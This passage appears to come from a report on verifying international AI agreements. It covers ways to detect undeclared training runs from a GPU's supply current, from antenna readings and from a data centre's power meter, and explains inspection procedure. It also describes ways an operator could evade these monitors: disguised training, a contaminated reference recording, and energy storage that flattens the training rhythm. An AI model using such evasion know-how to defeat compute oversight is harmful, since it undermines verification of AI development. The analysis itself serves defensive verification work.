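3. The inspector records declared work again on another day and sets the alarm threshold so that 95% of the new windows score below it.
4. During monitoring, the inspector scores a new window every second and flags it if the score is above the threshold. An alarm starts when at least three of five consecutive windows are flagged.

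The model in step 2 is an isolation forest, made up of 500 random trees. Each tree repeatedly splits the windows into groups at a random value of a randomly chosen feature. An unusual window ends up alone after fewer splits than a typical one. The forest computes each window's score from the average number of splits needed to isolate it across the trees.

Step 3 needs separate recordings because a model usually fits the data used to build it better than new data. If the inspector set the threshold using the original recordings, the threshold could be too low, and honestly declared work on another day would cause too many false alarms.

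No simulation like those used for reactors is available for the current a processor draws while running a declared AI workload, so Kimpson uses a measurement, called the reference recording, as the baseline. This baseline is reliable only if the inspector knows that nothing was wrong when the recording was made. The same is true of the earlier fuel cycle that Bulaevskaya and Bernstein used as a baseline.

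### Detection and false alarms

Kimpson's test flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. The model was fitted to data that contained no training, disguised or not. However, these windows came from the data used to develop the method, so the result is weaker evidence than a test on new recordings would be.

The monitoring test did use new recordings, all from one day. They included 192 episodes of training, each lasting from about five seconds to four minutes, hidden in periods of declared inference. Kimpson left out four episodes that the recording had cut short. The monitor detected all the other 188, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds between the start of training and the alarm.

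In 47 of the 188 episodes, an alarm was already on when the training began. Kimpson counted these as detected provided that the monitor rarely flagged the gaps between episodes, so a permanently active alarm is unlikely to explain the perfect score. The monitor also found all 188 episodes when Kimpson set the threshold so that anywhere from 1% to 10% of the windows in step 3 could exceed it, and under several other rules for starting an alarm.

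The monitor raised only one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for nearly all of that time, which makes the low false-alarm rate less impressive.

| Declared work on the test day | Hours monitored | False alarms | Highest rate consistent with the data (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating text | 0.475 | 0 | 6.3 an hour |
| Idle | 8.35 | 1 | 0.6 an hour |

For a GPU that generates text all day, the data are consistent with anything from no false alarms to about 150 a day. The test day included no prompt reading. Kimpson's data are therefore much better evidence of how well the test detects training than of how often it would falsely flag an honest operator.

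The margin for detecting hidden training is also small. The threshold was 0.629, and the hidden training that most resembled declared work never scored below 0.658. When Kimpson recalculated the threshold by resampling the recordings used to set it, it ranged from 0.545 to 0.641, so the highest value was only 0.017 below 0.658. With more varied declared work, the scores for declared work and hidden training could easily overlap.

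An alarm in this test means only that the GPU did something unlike the declared work. Non-AI work scored in about the same range as training and kept the monitor in alarm for 99.8% of the time it ran. The monitor also flagged a run that did all the computations of training but discarded every update, and so produced no model. How inspectors should respond to an alarm is therefore a separate question.

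A classifier's alarm is more specific because it indicates training in particular. Kimpson fitted a classifier to labelled recordings from the same GPU, and it detected hidden training nearly as well as the test based on declared work. It raised three false alarms in the 0.475 hours of text generation, while that test raised none. With so little data, this difference may be due to chance.

The classifiers did much worse when Kimpson fitted them to Gargiulo and Kulp's published recordings and applied them to the new ones. When the fitting data included disguised training, the classifier flagged every window of declared prompt reading as training. Without those examples, it flagged only 2.4% of the windows but missed one run of hidden training entirely. The comparison is imperfect because Kimpson's equipment sampled more slowly and the refitted classifier reached only 91% accuracy on Gargiulo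 and Kulp's own recordings. Still, the results suggest that a classifier's 97% accuracy on one set of recordings is a poor guide to its performance on another operator's declared work.

### When the reference recording is wrong

The test can recognise declared work only if it is in the reference. Suppose an honest operator declares text generation, prompt reading and idle time, but the inspectors record only text generation. When Kimpson tried this, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the GPU was idle. When the reference lacked only prompt reading, the monitor flagged every window of prompt reading.

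A monitor like this is useless until someone repairs the reference, but the problem is obvious. Kimpson calls this a loud failure. In one exception, an incomplete reference caused the monitor to miss all 188 episodes without raising any alarm on declared work.

A contaminated reference is more dangerous. If the GPU is training while the inspector records what is supposed to be declared work, the test may later accept training as normal. With contaminated references, Kimpson's monitor missed hidden training that it had previously caught and raised no extra alarms on declared work, so the result would look the same to the inspector as honest compliance.

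Kimpson's main recommendation is therefore that inspectors witness the reference recording, under conditions in which the operator cannot train. The study did not test how to do this, since Kimpson made all the reference recordings honestly. Inspectors would need an independent way to establish what the GPU was doing during the recording, which is the problem the electrical-current test is meant to solve. But they would need it only for the recording sessions, not for months of normal operation, so a slow or intrusive method might be acceptable.

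Kimpson compares this with a problem in nuclear disarmament. One way to confirm that an object is a warhead is to compare it with a template, a measurement of a warhead already known to be genuine. The hard part is showing that the template is authentic.

As a second safeguard, the inspector openly runs some training and checks that the monitor raises an alarm. In such a test, the monitor flagged 100% of the windows with a complete reference. With the incomplete reference that had failed silently, it flagged 0.17%, so a single test run would have exposed the problem.

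A test case has to resemble the hidden work that the inspector is worried about. With one contaminated reference, the monitor still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training but missed all of the disguised training that was hardest to recognise. The method's main advantage is that an inspector can build the test without examples of disguised training. Needing those examples to check whether the test still works weakens that advantage.

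Kimpson also recommends testing the monitor on declared work that was not used to build the reference. This would show how it responds to honest variation, including workloads that someone forgot to record.

### Changes from day to day

The same work does not produce exactly the same current every day. In a small check, Kimpson built references from about four minutes of text generation on a single day. On average, these references flagged 29% of the text generation recorded on other days, compared with 11% of the rest of the same run. Some of the 29% therefore comes from using so little data, but much of it comes from real differences between days.

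The full reference, built from recordings on several days, was far more stable. It flagged only five of 850 windows of text generation, each the first window of a run. It used a different rule for flagging windows, so the two results are not directly comparable, but the gap is large enough to support Kimpson's advice to record the declared work over several sessions.

The idle GPU was less predictable, with 9% of windows flagged on one day and only 0.1% the day before. The recording equipment may be part of the reason, because it had no filter to remove frequencies too high for it to record properly. These frequencies can dominate the signal when the current is small, as it is in an idle GPU. Kimpson did not test how a different recorder would change the scores.

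All the recordings of text generation came from a five-day period. An inspector monitoring a data centre would want to use a reference for months, through software updates, temperature changes and hardware ageing. Kimpson's data cover too short a period to show how often the inspector would have to renew the reference, and each renewal would also have to be witnessed.

### One GPU and a small model

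Kimpson's results come from a single GPU running one language model with 168 million weights. The smallest model in Gargiulo and Kulp's study was more than twenty times larger, and a leading AI company trains its models on many thousands of GPUs. Gargiulo and Kulp also used only one H200, so there is no published evidence that a reference or classifier built from one chip's supply current would work on a different chip.

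Larger training runs may be easier to recognise, because GPUs that train a model together have to exchange data constantly, in patterns that differ from those of inference. Rahman and Tajdari tested disguised training on machines with up to eight GPUs, and their classifier detected at least 99.6% of it. But they used on-chip readings, which include data traffic. A coil on a supply cable can detect this traffic only through its effect on the current, and it does not measure the current that reaches the GPU through its slot in the computer.

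The test would be harder if the declared work were more varied. A real operator might serve dozens of models to a changing number of users, and the reference would have to include every kind of declared work. The broader the range of work that the test accepts as normal, the more likely some training is to resemble part of it. Kimpson did not test how quickly the method would get worse as the declared work became more varied, or how much the extra recordings would cost.

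The disguises in Kimpson's study were also fixed in advance rather than adjusted in response to the detector, and they did not include the type that had most reduced detection in the two earlier studies. The 99.9% detection rate therefore applies to the five disguises tested and may not hold against a well-funded operator who had studied the method.

### Reading the clock with an antenna

Besides drawing supply current, a GPU emits weak radio waves at the frequencies at which its circuits switch and at multiples of those frequencies. An antenna would have to pick up these waves for an inspector to learn the clock speed needed to tighten the bound β.

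Experiments on consumer graphics cards have been discouraging so far. In *Graphics Peeping Unit*, Zhan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) examined six AMD and Nvidia cards. They easily detected the memory clock, in many cases from more than six metres away, but found hardly any signal from the clock of the processor cores, which do the arithmetic. The memory clock is a poor substitute because it usually stays at one frequency while the core clock varies within a range. Its signal can therefore show roughly what state the card is in, but not how fast the cores are running.

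Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Kraken*, did detect a signal at the core clock's frequency on a newer consumer card, with the antenna 25 cm and 100 cm away. It was much weaker than the memory signal, and its frequency did not always match the clock speed reported by the card's software. Under a heavier load, the software reported that the clock had risen from 2,565 to 2,865 MHz, but the antenna picked up almost nothing at the higher frequency and still detected a signal at the lower one.

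Horvath and colleagues suggest that the clock may have been jumping between the two frequencies. Whatever the cause, an inspector relying on the antenna could have misjudged the clock speed by about 12%. A rack in a data centre would be harder to check, because the inspector would have to separate the signals of many chips running close together at similar frequencies.

Reading the clock in this way remains untested as a means of checking an operator's declaration.

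Operators would also have reason to worry about an antenna near their machines, because Xiao, Feng and colleagues recovered the complete architecture of neural networks from a GPU's electromagnetic emissions several metres away. An inspector might reduce this risk by recording less detail. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier lost only about two percentage points of accuracy when they kept one reading in 256, although they did not test how much confidential information remained in the reduced recordings.

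## Detecting a training run at a data centre's power meter

A coil on one GPU's supply cable measures only that GPU, and a data centre has thousands. A power meter on the building's main supply covers all of them, but it takes far fewer readings and measures only the combined power of all the machines. Large training runs still show up in its readings because their GPUs raise and lower their power in unison, about once a second.

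### Why training pulses

A large training run divides its data among thousands of GPUs. In each training step, every GPU does the forward and backward passes on its own share of the data, at close to its maximum power. The GPUs then exchange their results so that every copy of the model receives the same update. During the exchange, the GPUs do little arithmetic, and their power can fall almost to the idle level. No GPU can start the next step until all of them have finished, so they stay synchronised.

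Power draw rises and falls with each training iteration, at a rate called the iteration cadence. Engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA published power readings from a large training job on H100s in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025). Most of the variation was between 0.2 and 3 Hz (cycles per second). In *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, Ko and Zhu (2025) combined published measurements into a model of a typical run. In their model, the cadence is between 0.5 and 1.5 Hz, computing takes up 55 to 80% of each iteration, and power drops by about 30% for the rest.

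The pulse is visible from outside because the GPUs are synchronised. If 10,000 GPUs each vary by 300 W at the same moment, their total power draw varies by 3 MW. If these variations were independent, most would cancel and the total would vary by only about 30 kW, because the sum of independent fluctuations grows with the square root of the number of GPUs.

Inference is much closer to the independent case, because users' requests arrive at different times. Power traces in *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) show repeated drops during training and irregular bursts during inference. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) also reports that inference does not create patterns like those of training.

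### What reaches the meter

Grid power reaches the GPUs through transformers, distribution units, server power supplies and usually an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which bridges short power cuts with batteries. This equipment smooths out very fast changes in the GPUs' power draw. According to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026), a GPU can change its power within microseconds, but the facility's total takes roughly 50 milliseconds to follow. A one-second cycle is much slower than that, so it should still be visible at the meter unless someone has installed extra equipment to smooth it.

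The meter also records the power used by everything else in the building. A constant load, such as lighting or steadily running pumps, raises the total but adds no rhythm. Cooling that changes over minutes adds a slow drift. Other computing jobs cause more trouble, because small training runs have rhythms of their own.

The meter also has to be on the right cable. When several data centres share a grid connection, grid operators generally cannot tell from a measurement there which site is the main source of an oscillation, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids*. A site can also have more than one supply, and an inspector would then need to measure all of them.

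### Following a wandering rhythm

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, designed a test for the iteration cadence and tried it on simulated data. In their simulated data centre, one main job accounts for 90% of the peak AI power, and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs share the other 10%. The main job is the declared inference if the operator is honest, and a training run otherwise. The small jobs run in both cases, so the test has to find a large training run among small ones.

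Each test uses five minutes of readings, taken 20 times a second.

1. The inspector cuts the readings into 36 overlapping frames, each 16 seconds long, and calculates how strongly the power varies at each frequency in each frame. The test considers only frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz, which it divides into 23 narrow bins.
2. In each frame, the inspector divides every bin's strength by the median for that frame and takes the logarithm. A general increase in fluctuations then makes no difference, but a bin that stands out from its neighbours gets a high value.
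3. A search program picks one bin in each frame so that the 36 bins together form the best path through the five minutes. The path collects the value of each bin it passes through and loses one point for every bin it moves up or down between frames.
4. The inspector divides the path's total by 36 to get a score, and raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold.

The penalty in step 3 lets the path follow a real rhythm but makes it less likely to jump between random peaks. A bin ten times as strong as the median adds 2.3 points, the natural logarithm of 10. If the cadence moves to the next bin, following it subtracts one point but adds 2.3. Jumping to a random peak five bins away would subtract five points, which is more than the peak would usually add.

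The Viterbi algorithm finds the best of about 10^49 possible paths without trying them all. Engineers also use it in passive sonar to follow the sound of a vessel.

Every trace, including one of pure inference, has a best path, so the inspector needs to know what scores honest operation produces. Kimpson and colleagues simulated 200 traces of declared inference and set the threshold at about 0.91, so that 1% of them would raise an alarm. In one inference trace that they plotted, the best path connected chance fluctuations and scored 0.73.

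### Why fixed-frequency tests fail

The cadence of iterations drifts in a real training run. Every iteration waits for the slowest GPU, and an overheated chip or a congested network link can slow a run by tens of percent for tens of seconds to hours. A simpler test that looks for one sharp peak in the spectrum of the whole trace would need a constant cadence.

Kimpson and colleagues compared their tracker with a test of this simpler kind. That test uses segments of about 51 seconds, long enough to distinguish frequencies 0.02 Hz apart. If the cadence drifts across a 0.4 Hz range, its energy spreads across about 20 of these 0.02 Hz steps and no peak stands out.

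| Drift of the cadence (standard deviation) | Tracker: runs detected | Fixed-frequency test: runs detected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98% |
| 0.1 Hz | 100% | 59% |
| 0.4 Hz | 100% | 23% |
| 0.8 Hz | 99% | – |
| 1.5 Hz | 96% | – |

These detection rates are for single five-minute traces at a 1% false-alarm rate, with an operator who does not try to hide the run. A second fixed-frequency test, which needs the rhythm to stay regular for the full five minutes, detected at most 3% of runs even without drift.

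The conditions in the last two rows are harsher than an honest run is likely to produce. In a run with a cadence of 1 Hz, a slowdown of tens of percent lowers the frequency by a few tenths of a hertz. That drift is already enough to make the fixed-frequency tests fail, so the tracker has an advantage even in less extreme cases.

A benchmark that was given the exact average spectrum of both kinds of work detected every run at every level of drift. The tracker, which relies only on the rhythm moving slowly, always detected at least 96% of runs. A cleverer test could therefore do only slightly better at detecting undisguised training in this simulation. The comparison does not test whether the simulation resembles a real data centre.

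### The meter

This needs only modest equipment. Kimpson and colleagues varied how many readings the meter takes per second and the period over which it averages each one.

| Readings | Averaging period | Runs detected |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 20 a second | none | close to 100% |
| 1 a second | none | 33% |
| 1 every two seconds | none | no better than chance |
| 20 a second | 0.5 seconds | 94% |
| 20 a second | 1 second | 32% |

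Averaging power readings over one second hides a 1 Hz rhythm because each reading covers exactly one cycle, so all the readings come out the same. Averaging over half a second leaves about 64% of the swing.

A meter that takes two readings a second can only represent rhythms up to 1 Hz, and about half of the simulated cadences are faster. The tracker still found them because a faster rhythm, sampled too slowly, shows up at a false lower frequency. A 1.3 Hz cadence, for example, appears at 0.7 Hz. Many instruments have a filter that prevents this, and a meter with one would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole search band.

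The filter would be useful because other equipment can also produce false frequencies. *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues, 2026) describes a cryptocurrency mine in Texas where an instrument reporting 30 times a second showed a 25 MW oscillation at about 7.5 Hz. A faster recorder showed that it was actually 50 MW at 23 Hz. At a Virginia data centre that was not training AI, a faulty UPS caused an oscillation at about 14.7 Hz for two hours. An unfiltered meter taking two instantaneous readings a second would have shown it at 0.7 Hz, in the middle of the band the tracker searches for training.

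Ordinary grid monitoring reports every one to five seconds, which is too slow for this test. At least one operator's own equipment is also too slow. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a monitoring system that reads even critical devices at most once every three seconds. Phasor measurement units, which many transmission companies already use, report 30 to 120 times a second and would be fast enough.

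More such instruments may soon be in place for unrelated reasons. In May 2026 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) issued an alert about data centres and other large computing loads. NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) asks transmission companies to install recorders for these loads, and grid planners to find out whether each facility is for AI training, inference or something else. Neither step is mandatory. An inspector would still have to own or secure the meter, since the simulated test assumes that the operator cannot tamper with it.

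### False alarms over a day

A day contains 288 five-minute windows, so an inspector who tested each one separately at a 1% false-alarm rate would get about three false alarms a day from an honest operator. If the windows are independent, the chance of a day without a false alarm would be about 6%.

The 1% false-alarm rate is itself approximate, because only two of the 200 honest traces score above the threshold. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3% to 3.6%, which would mean between one and ten false alarms a day.

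Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the windows into one decision about the whole period. For each window they calculate p, roughly the share of 5,000 simulated honest windows that scored at least as high. They convert p into a factor

e = 1 / (2√p)

and multiply the factors together as the day goes on. The alarm starts when the product exceeds 1,000.

A typical honest window has a p of about 0.5, which multiplies the product by 0.7. A window in the top 1% multiplies it by 5, so a single unlucky window does not matter much. A window that scores above all 5,000 honest ones multiplies it by about 35, and two in a row are enough for an alarm, since 35 × 35 is more than 1,000. A plain training run could therefore set off the alarm within about ten minutes.

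If an honest operator's windows are independent, the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below one in 1,000, however long the inspector keeps watching. Three false alarms occurred in 2,000 simulated honest days, which is consistent with that limit. A real site could raise false alarms more often if some piece of equipment had a weak rhythm that lasted for weeks, because unlucky windows would then come in long sequences and the product would keep growing.

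### Disguised training

Kimpson and colleagues also simulated eight ways of disguising a training run, at 46 settings in all. The tracker still detected at least 95% of five-minute windows at 43 of those settings. The strongest disguise they found, a variant outside those 46, hid 73% of windows.

The combined test usually detects a run that lasts for days, even when most of its windows are hidden. With the strongest disguise, it caught 44% of runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. Longer monitoring would catch few of the rest. In 25 of the 200 simulated runs, the product of the factors did not tend to grow, so the test would probably never have flagged them.

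A more thorough statistical method raised detection of the strongest disguise only from 28% to 36% of windows, because most of the information was gone from the signal.

The disguise also makes training less efficient. Kimpson and colleagues trained a small language model, with 30 million weights, to the same quality with and without it. The most effective disguise needed 93% more computation, and the second most effective needed 267% more. When the researchers tuned the training settings, the 93% fell to 81%, which is a better guide to the extra computation a capable operator would need. Nobody has measured the extra computation for a model of the size that leading companies train, or for disguises beyond those in the study.

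### Other loads with a similar rhythm

The tracker looks for a steady rhythm and has no way of knowing what caused it. To see how much this matters, Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that do not train a model:

- a program that does all the work of training but throws the result away
- a program that calculates the updates to a model's weights but never applies them
- a repetitive calculation unrelated to AI
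- a power controller that switches up and down at 0.4 Hz
- inference requests that arrive in regular waves

The inspector had more to work with than the tracker's score. Three classifiers perfectly separated simulated training from ordinary simulated inference. One used seven features of the power trace, one used eight, and one used the trace's shape. With thresholds set for a 1% false-alarm rate on ordinary inference, all three also flagged as training at least 97% of the traces from each of the five non-training loads.

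If two loads produce the same power trace, any test that uses only the trace must give the same result for both, so better classifiers would not solve this problem.

The first two loads are unlikely to cause problems for an honest operator, but the others resemble ordinary operations. Kimpson and colleagues point out that inference can become regular too, for example when a company runs a large batch of evaluations overnight or uses a group of servers only for reading prompts. The Uptime Institute's observation that inference lacks training's pattern therefore probably holds best for a service answering many users at once.

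Power-control equipment is a more constant source of rhythm. On an A100, Kimpson and colleagues measured an oscillation between 0.31 and 0.45 Hz from the card's own power management. It appeared whenever the load varied, and it lies inside the search band. It should matter less at the scale of a data centre, because the controllers of different cards are not synchronised and their oscillations partly cancel. With 10,000 cards, the training rhythm would grow about 100 times as much as the controllers' combined oscillation. An oscillation from a single device that serves the whole building, such as a UPS, would not be weakened in this way.

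Physicists who search for gravitational waves have a similar problem, and keep a catalogue of the frequencies their instruments produce. An inspector could compile such a catalogue for each data centre, but would need access to the hardware, and would miss any training run whose signal was at an ignored frequency.

Cooling seems less of a threat. Kimpson and colleagues model it as a slow drift in total power, mostly at frequencies below the search band. But they had no measurements from a real cooling plant, so they could not check whether fans or pumps ever cycle at around 1 Hz.

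Permitted training is harder to deal with. An agreement might allow fine-tuning, or training below a certain size, and the power draw of those jobs also pulses. In the simulation, they made up only a tenth of the AI power, and the honest traces used to set the threshold already included them. If an operator were allowed to use half the building for many medium-sized runs, the tracker would detect their pulses, and the inspector would have to work out whether any of the runs was too large.

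The cadence of the power swings would tell an inspector how long a training run lasted, but not how many operations it performed. Runs of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP could pulse at the same rate. The size of the swings doesn't give the number of operations either, because it depends on how far power falls during each exchange. To estimate the amount of computation, the inspector would have to return to the total energy, which bounds it only loosely.

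### Smoothing for the grid

An honest operator may have good reason to remove the rhythm from its power draw. Choukse and colleagues explain that power swings of tens or hundreds of megawatts can occur at the frequencies at which long transmission lines or turbine shafts in power stations naturally oscillate. The oscillation then grows and, in the worst case, damages the turbine.

Grid companies have started to limit how much a large load's power draw can fluctuate. Chatterjee and colleagues list several proposals, including one from the Texas grid operator that would bar a load from repeatedly changing by more than 10 MW within five seconds. Cheerla and Yogarathnam report that Southern Company, a US utility, caps variations between 0.1 and 5 Hz at 10 MW.

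With the 30% drop in Ko and Zhu's model, the power draw of a 100 MW training run would swing by 30 MW. That swing would have to shrink by two-thirds to stay within 10 MW, or by about 97% for a 1 GW run.

Choukse and colleagues compare three ways of doing this.

| Method | Main cost | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Software that gives GPUs extra work when power drops | wasted energy, and up to 5% slower training | depends on the settings |
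| A minimum power level built into the GPU | 10.5% more energy in a simulation with the minimum at 90% of rated power | variation of at least 20% of the GPU's rated power |
| Energy storage in each rack | extra equipment and space | possibly very little |

They recommend combining storage with one of the other two methods. Operators can already set a minimum power level on NVIDIA's GB200, but this alone would leave a rhythm that a meter might still detect.

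How much smoothing the tracker can tolerate is only partly known. Kimpson and colleagues simulated a power supply that removed half of the swing at frequencies near the cadence, and the detection rate fell by no more than two percentage points. When the supply removed 90 to 100% near the middle of the search band, the rate fell to between 45% and 63%. This suggests that a 100 MW run could meet a 10 MW limit and remain detectable, while a 1 GW run might not. However, the simulated supply smoothed only a limited range of frequencies, and real equipment could behave differently.

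Energy storage large enough to flatten the load would hide the training run from a passive meter on the building's supply. Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate this case, but they suggest putting a meter between the storage and the GPUs, or on the storage itself, which has to charge and discharge at the training run's cadence. If the storage is in the racks, either option brings the inspector much closer to the chips and is less simple than using a single meter on the building's supply.

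Smoothing also makes a quiet meter hard to interpret. The operator might be running inference, or training with equipment that the local utility required.

### Rhythms at a real data centre

Nobody has tested the tracker on a real facility. Ko and Zhu based their model of training on published measurements, but they note that data from the newest data centres are not public. The model of inference has weaker support, because Kimpson and colleagues built it from how such services work and did not check it against measured power. They made its fluctuations strong so that the test would not be too easy, but the false-alarm rates still depend on that model, and no one knows how much a real service would differ from it.

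Measuring a single GPU cannot show whether a training run is detectable at a data centre's power meter. On one A100, the cadence changed the power by only about 0.4%, because a GPU working alone does not have to wait for others. Kimpson and colleagues plan to measure many GPUs training together with an external meter, but do not yet have the equipment.

The closest real evidence comes from Dominion Energy, a Virginia utility that had about a year of readings from a 100 MW data centre. In July 2025, after a power line went out of service, its engineers saw swings of 10 to 15 MW on another line and suspected that the grid had become unstable. *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior* (Mishra, Pudasaini et al., 2026) traced the swings to the data centre, whose load rose and fell at 0.4 Hz in normal operation. A later paper, *When AI Data Center Dynamics Shift* (Mishra, Delaree et al.,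 2026), identifies the site as an AI training load.

This confirms that a regular computing rhythm can pass through a building's power equipment and remain visible on the grid. It also shows two difficulties that the simulation leaves out.

The rhythm was often below 0.3 Hz, the lowest frequency the tracker searches. Its most common value was 0.2 Hz, although it was 0.7 Hz in summer 2024 and 0.4 Hz a year later. The tracker might still have picked up a multiple of this frequency, such as 0.4 or 0.6 Hz, because the swings were not smooth waves. The search could be extended to lower frequencies, but that needs longer frames, which make a drifting rhythm harder to follow.

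The site's behaviour also changed completely every few days or weeks. Mishra and colleagues warn that monitoring systems with fixed thresholds can raise many false alarms when normal behaviour shifts in this way. If an inspector set the threshold from a week of inference they had witnessed, the operator's next software update could make it obsolete.

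## What an alarm can establish in an agreement on AI

An alarm from any of these tests means the measurement does not fit the declaration. It does not show that the operator trained a model or broke a rule. The operator may have updated its software, run a permitted job that was missing from the reference recording, or made a mistake in the declaration. The sensor may be faulty. Even if undeclared training caused the alarm, the run may have been too small for the agreement to forbid it.

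A test can also raise no alarm when an operator breaks the rules. If an agreement forbids a training run and the operator openly declares it, the measurement will match the declaration. Baker and colleagues therefore distinguish false declarations from honest declarations of prohibited activity, and a meter does not help with the second.

How likely an alarm is to be true depends partly on how common undeclared training is. Suppose inspectors run 1,000 tests with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate. If undeclared training is happening in ten of those cases, they can expect about ten true alarms and ten false ones. If it is happening in only one, about nine in ten alarms will be false.

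### From an alarm to an inquiry

In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA calls anything that needs clarification or follow-up an implementation issue. It defines a discrepancy as an inconsistency in the operator's records, or between the records and what inspectors or their surveillance equipment observe. An alarm from a power meter would be closest to a discrepancy. If nobody can find an innocent explanation for a discrepancy, the IAEA may determine that declared material is missing.

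An anomaly is an unusual condition that might result from diversion or misuse, or that prevents the IAEA from reaching a conclusion about the state. Examples can include refusing access to inspectors, tampering with their equipment, or a question that remains open after follow-up. But the technical report *Quality assurance measures applicable to IAEA anomaly and discrepancy resolution* notes that anomalies and discrepancies normally have innocent causes. An inquiry is meant to find out how significant they are.

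AI inspectors would need a similar procedure. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, points out that a technical mismatch looks the same whether it comes from cheating, a random hardware error or faulty evaluation software. The system will deter few operators if they can dismiss every alarm as a malfunction, and the agreement will soon collapse if inspectors treat every malfunction as a violation.

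Cankaya proposes testing the system beforehand, learning what usually causes false alarms, and agreeing on steps of increasing disclosure that always end by attributing the alarm to error or malice. Attributing every alarm may not be possible, since even the IAEA's definitions allow for questions that follow-up does not resolve.

Baker and colleagues suggest five responses to ambiguous evidence, from mildest to most severe:

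1. Ask the operator for clarification, perhaps through a standing commission of experts like those in nuclear arms control.
2. Investigate the site, staff or activity in question more closely, for example by checking a larger random sample of the work.
3. Use methods that reveal more than the agreement normally allows.
4. Demand that the operator switch off some or all of its machines during the investigation.
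5. Impose part of a penalty.

The first step is easy enough to use often, but a pause is too disruptive for that, since a site with 10,000 chips would lose 240,000 chip-hours for every day it was off. A single alarm could hardly justify a pause when the tests can raise several false alarms a day.

### What a sensor can check

According to Baker and colleagues, an inspector must verify four things to know whether an operator is following the rules. The table lists each one with what a power or current sensor can contribute.

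| What the inspector must verify | What a sensor contributes |
|---|---|
| The declared work ran as declared | Limited evidence about the kind of work, but not which model ran or what it produced |
| The declared work follows the rules | Nothing, since the inspector has to examine the models, data and code |
| Declared data centres did no other large-scale work | Its main use, by limiting or flagging undeclared work |
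| No undeclared data centres exist | Nothing, if no sensor is installed there |

The first row shows a gap in the power method, so Kimpson and colleagues had to assume that the declared work ran when they calculated β, the bound on hidden compute.

A determined cheat would try to evade whichever of the four checks was least likely to catch it. If sensors caught 99% of undeclared training at declared sites but inspectors found only 30% of undeclared sites, the cheat would train at an undeclared site and face about a 30% chance of being caught, even if the sensors were made more accurate.

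Baker and colleagues propose six "layers" of verification, each a set of methods that could in principle cover all four points, so that the layers back each other up. Physical sensors form one of these layers only when combined with other methods, such as re-running declared work and tracking chips.

| Layer | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Signed records of the code and data that each chip used | Researchers have repeatedly broken such features, and replacing insecure chips would be expensive |
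| Devices that record network traffic | The data that chips exchange, for comparison with the declared work | The most thorough versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors, with re-running of declared work | An estimate of total computation that does not rely on the operator's chips or software | Wide margins of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff, including about undeclared sites | Depend on how many people know and how loyal they are |
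| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between people's accounts | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Evidence gathered without the operator's cooperation | Other parties may be unable to check it |

The three layers that rely on people need little new technology, so they could start sooner. The size of AI projects also helps, because many of the people involved might notice a false declaration. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google DeepMind's paper on Gemini lists 1,254. Baker and colleagues expect this advantage to shrink as AI systems take over more of the work.

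### Data centres without a meter

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that inspectors can still use satellite images to find most undeclared data centres with at least 10,000 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips. A site of that size draws about 10 MW and needs large, distinctive cooling equipment. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment resembles that of many ordinary commercial buildings, and at 100 there is little to see from outside. One image classifier found every data centre above 10 MW in its test but missed all four smaller ones.

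Satellites may well miss a site as small as 1,000 chips, but a training run there could still reach the EU's 10^25 threshold in about ten months.

Electricity records have a similar limit. A site with 100 chips uses about 100 kW, as do many mid-sized commercial customers, so its consumption would not stand out. Koopmanschap and Barten think it is impossible to rule out even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if someone deliberately hides it. They add that their 10,000-chip limit rests on a single open-source analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

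Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres. Developers can increasingly split one training run across several small data centres, so finding the large ones may not be enough. The chips also come from very few suppliers. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a declared data centre, then use cameras and repeat visits to check that it stays there.

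The chips already sold remain to be accounted for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them, but the facilities it identified hold only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further research could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. About 1% of those would fill a 10,000-chip data centre.

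### Accounting for the computing time

At a declared site, the inspector can follow up an alarm by working out how much of the available computing time the declared work explains. One of the methods Baker and colleagues describe uses the formula

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × assumed utilisation)

The inspector uses an assumed utilisation to estimate how many chip-hours the declared work needed, then subtracts that estimate from the hours that the chips were active. The assumed utilisation has to be high, or the operator could run its declared work more efficiently than the inspector thought possible and use the spare time for undeclared work. But a high assumption is unfair to an honest operator whose software is slow. At 21% utilisation, a run of 10^26 operations on H100s takes about 134 million chip-hours. An inspector who assumed 45% would count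 only 62 million as explained, and more than half of the honest operator's computing time would look suspicious.

Baker and colleagues suggest assuming a utilisation that operators can reach in practice and helping slower operators to reach it. Some difference in utilisation would probably remain.

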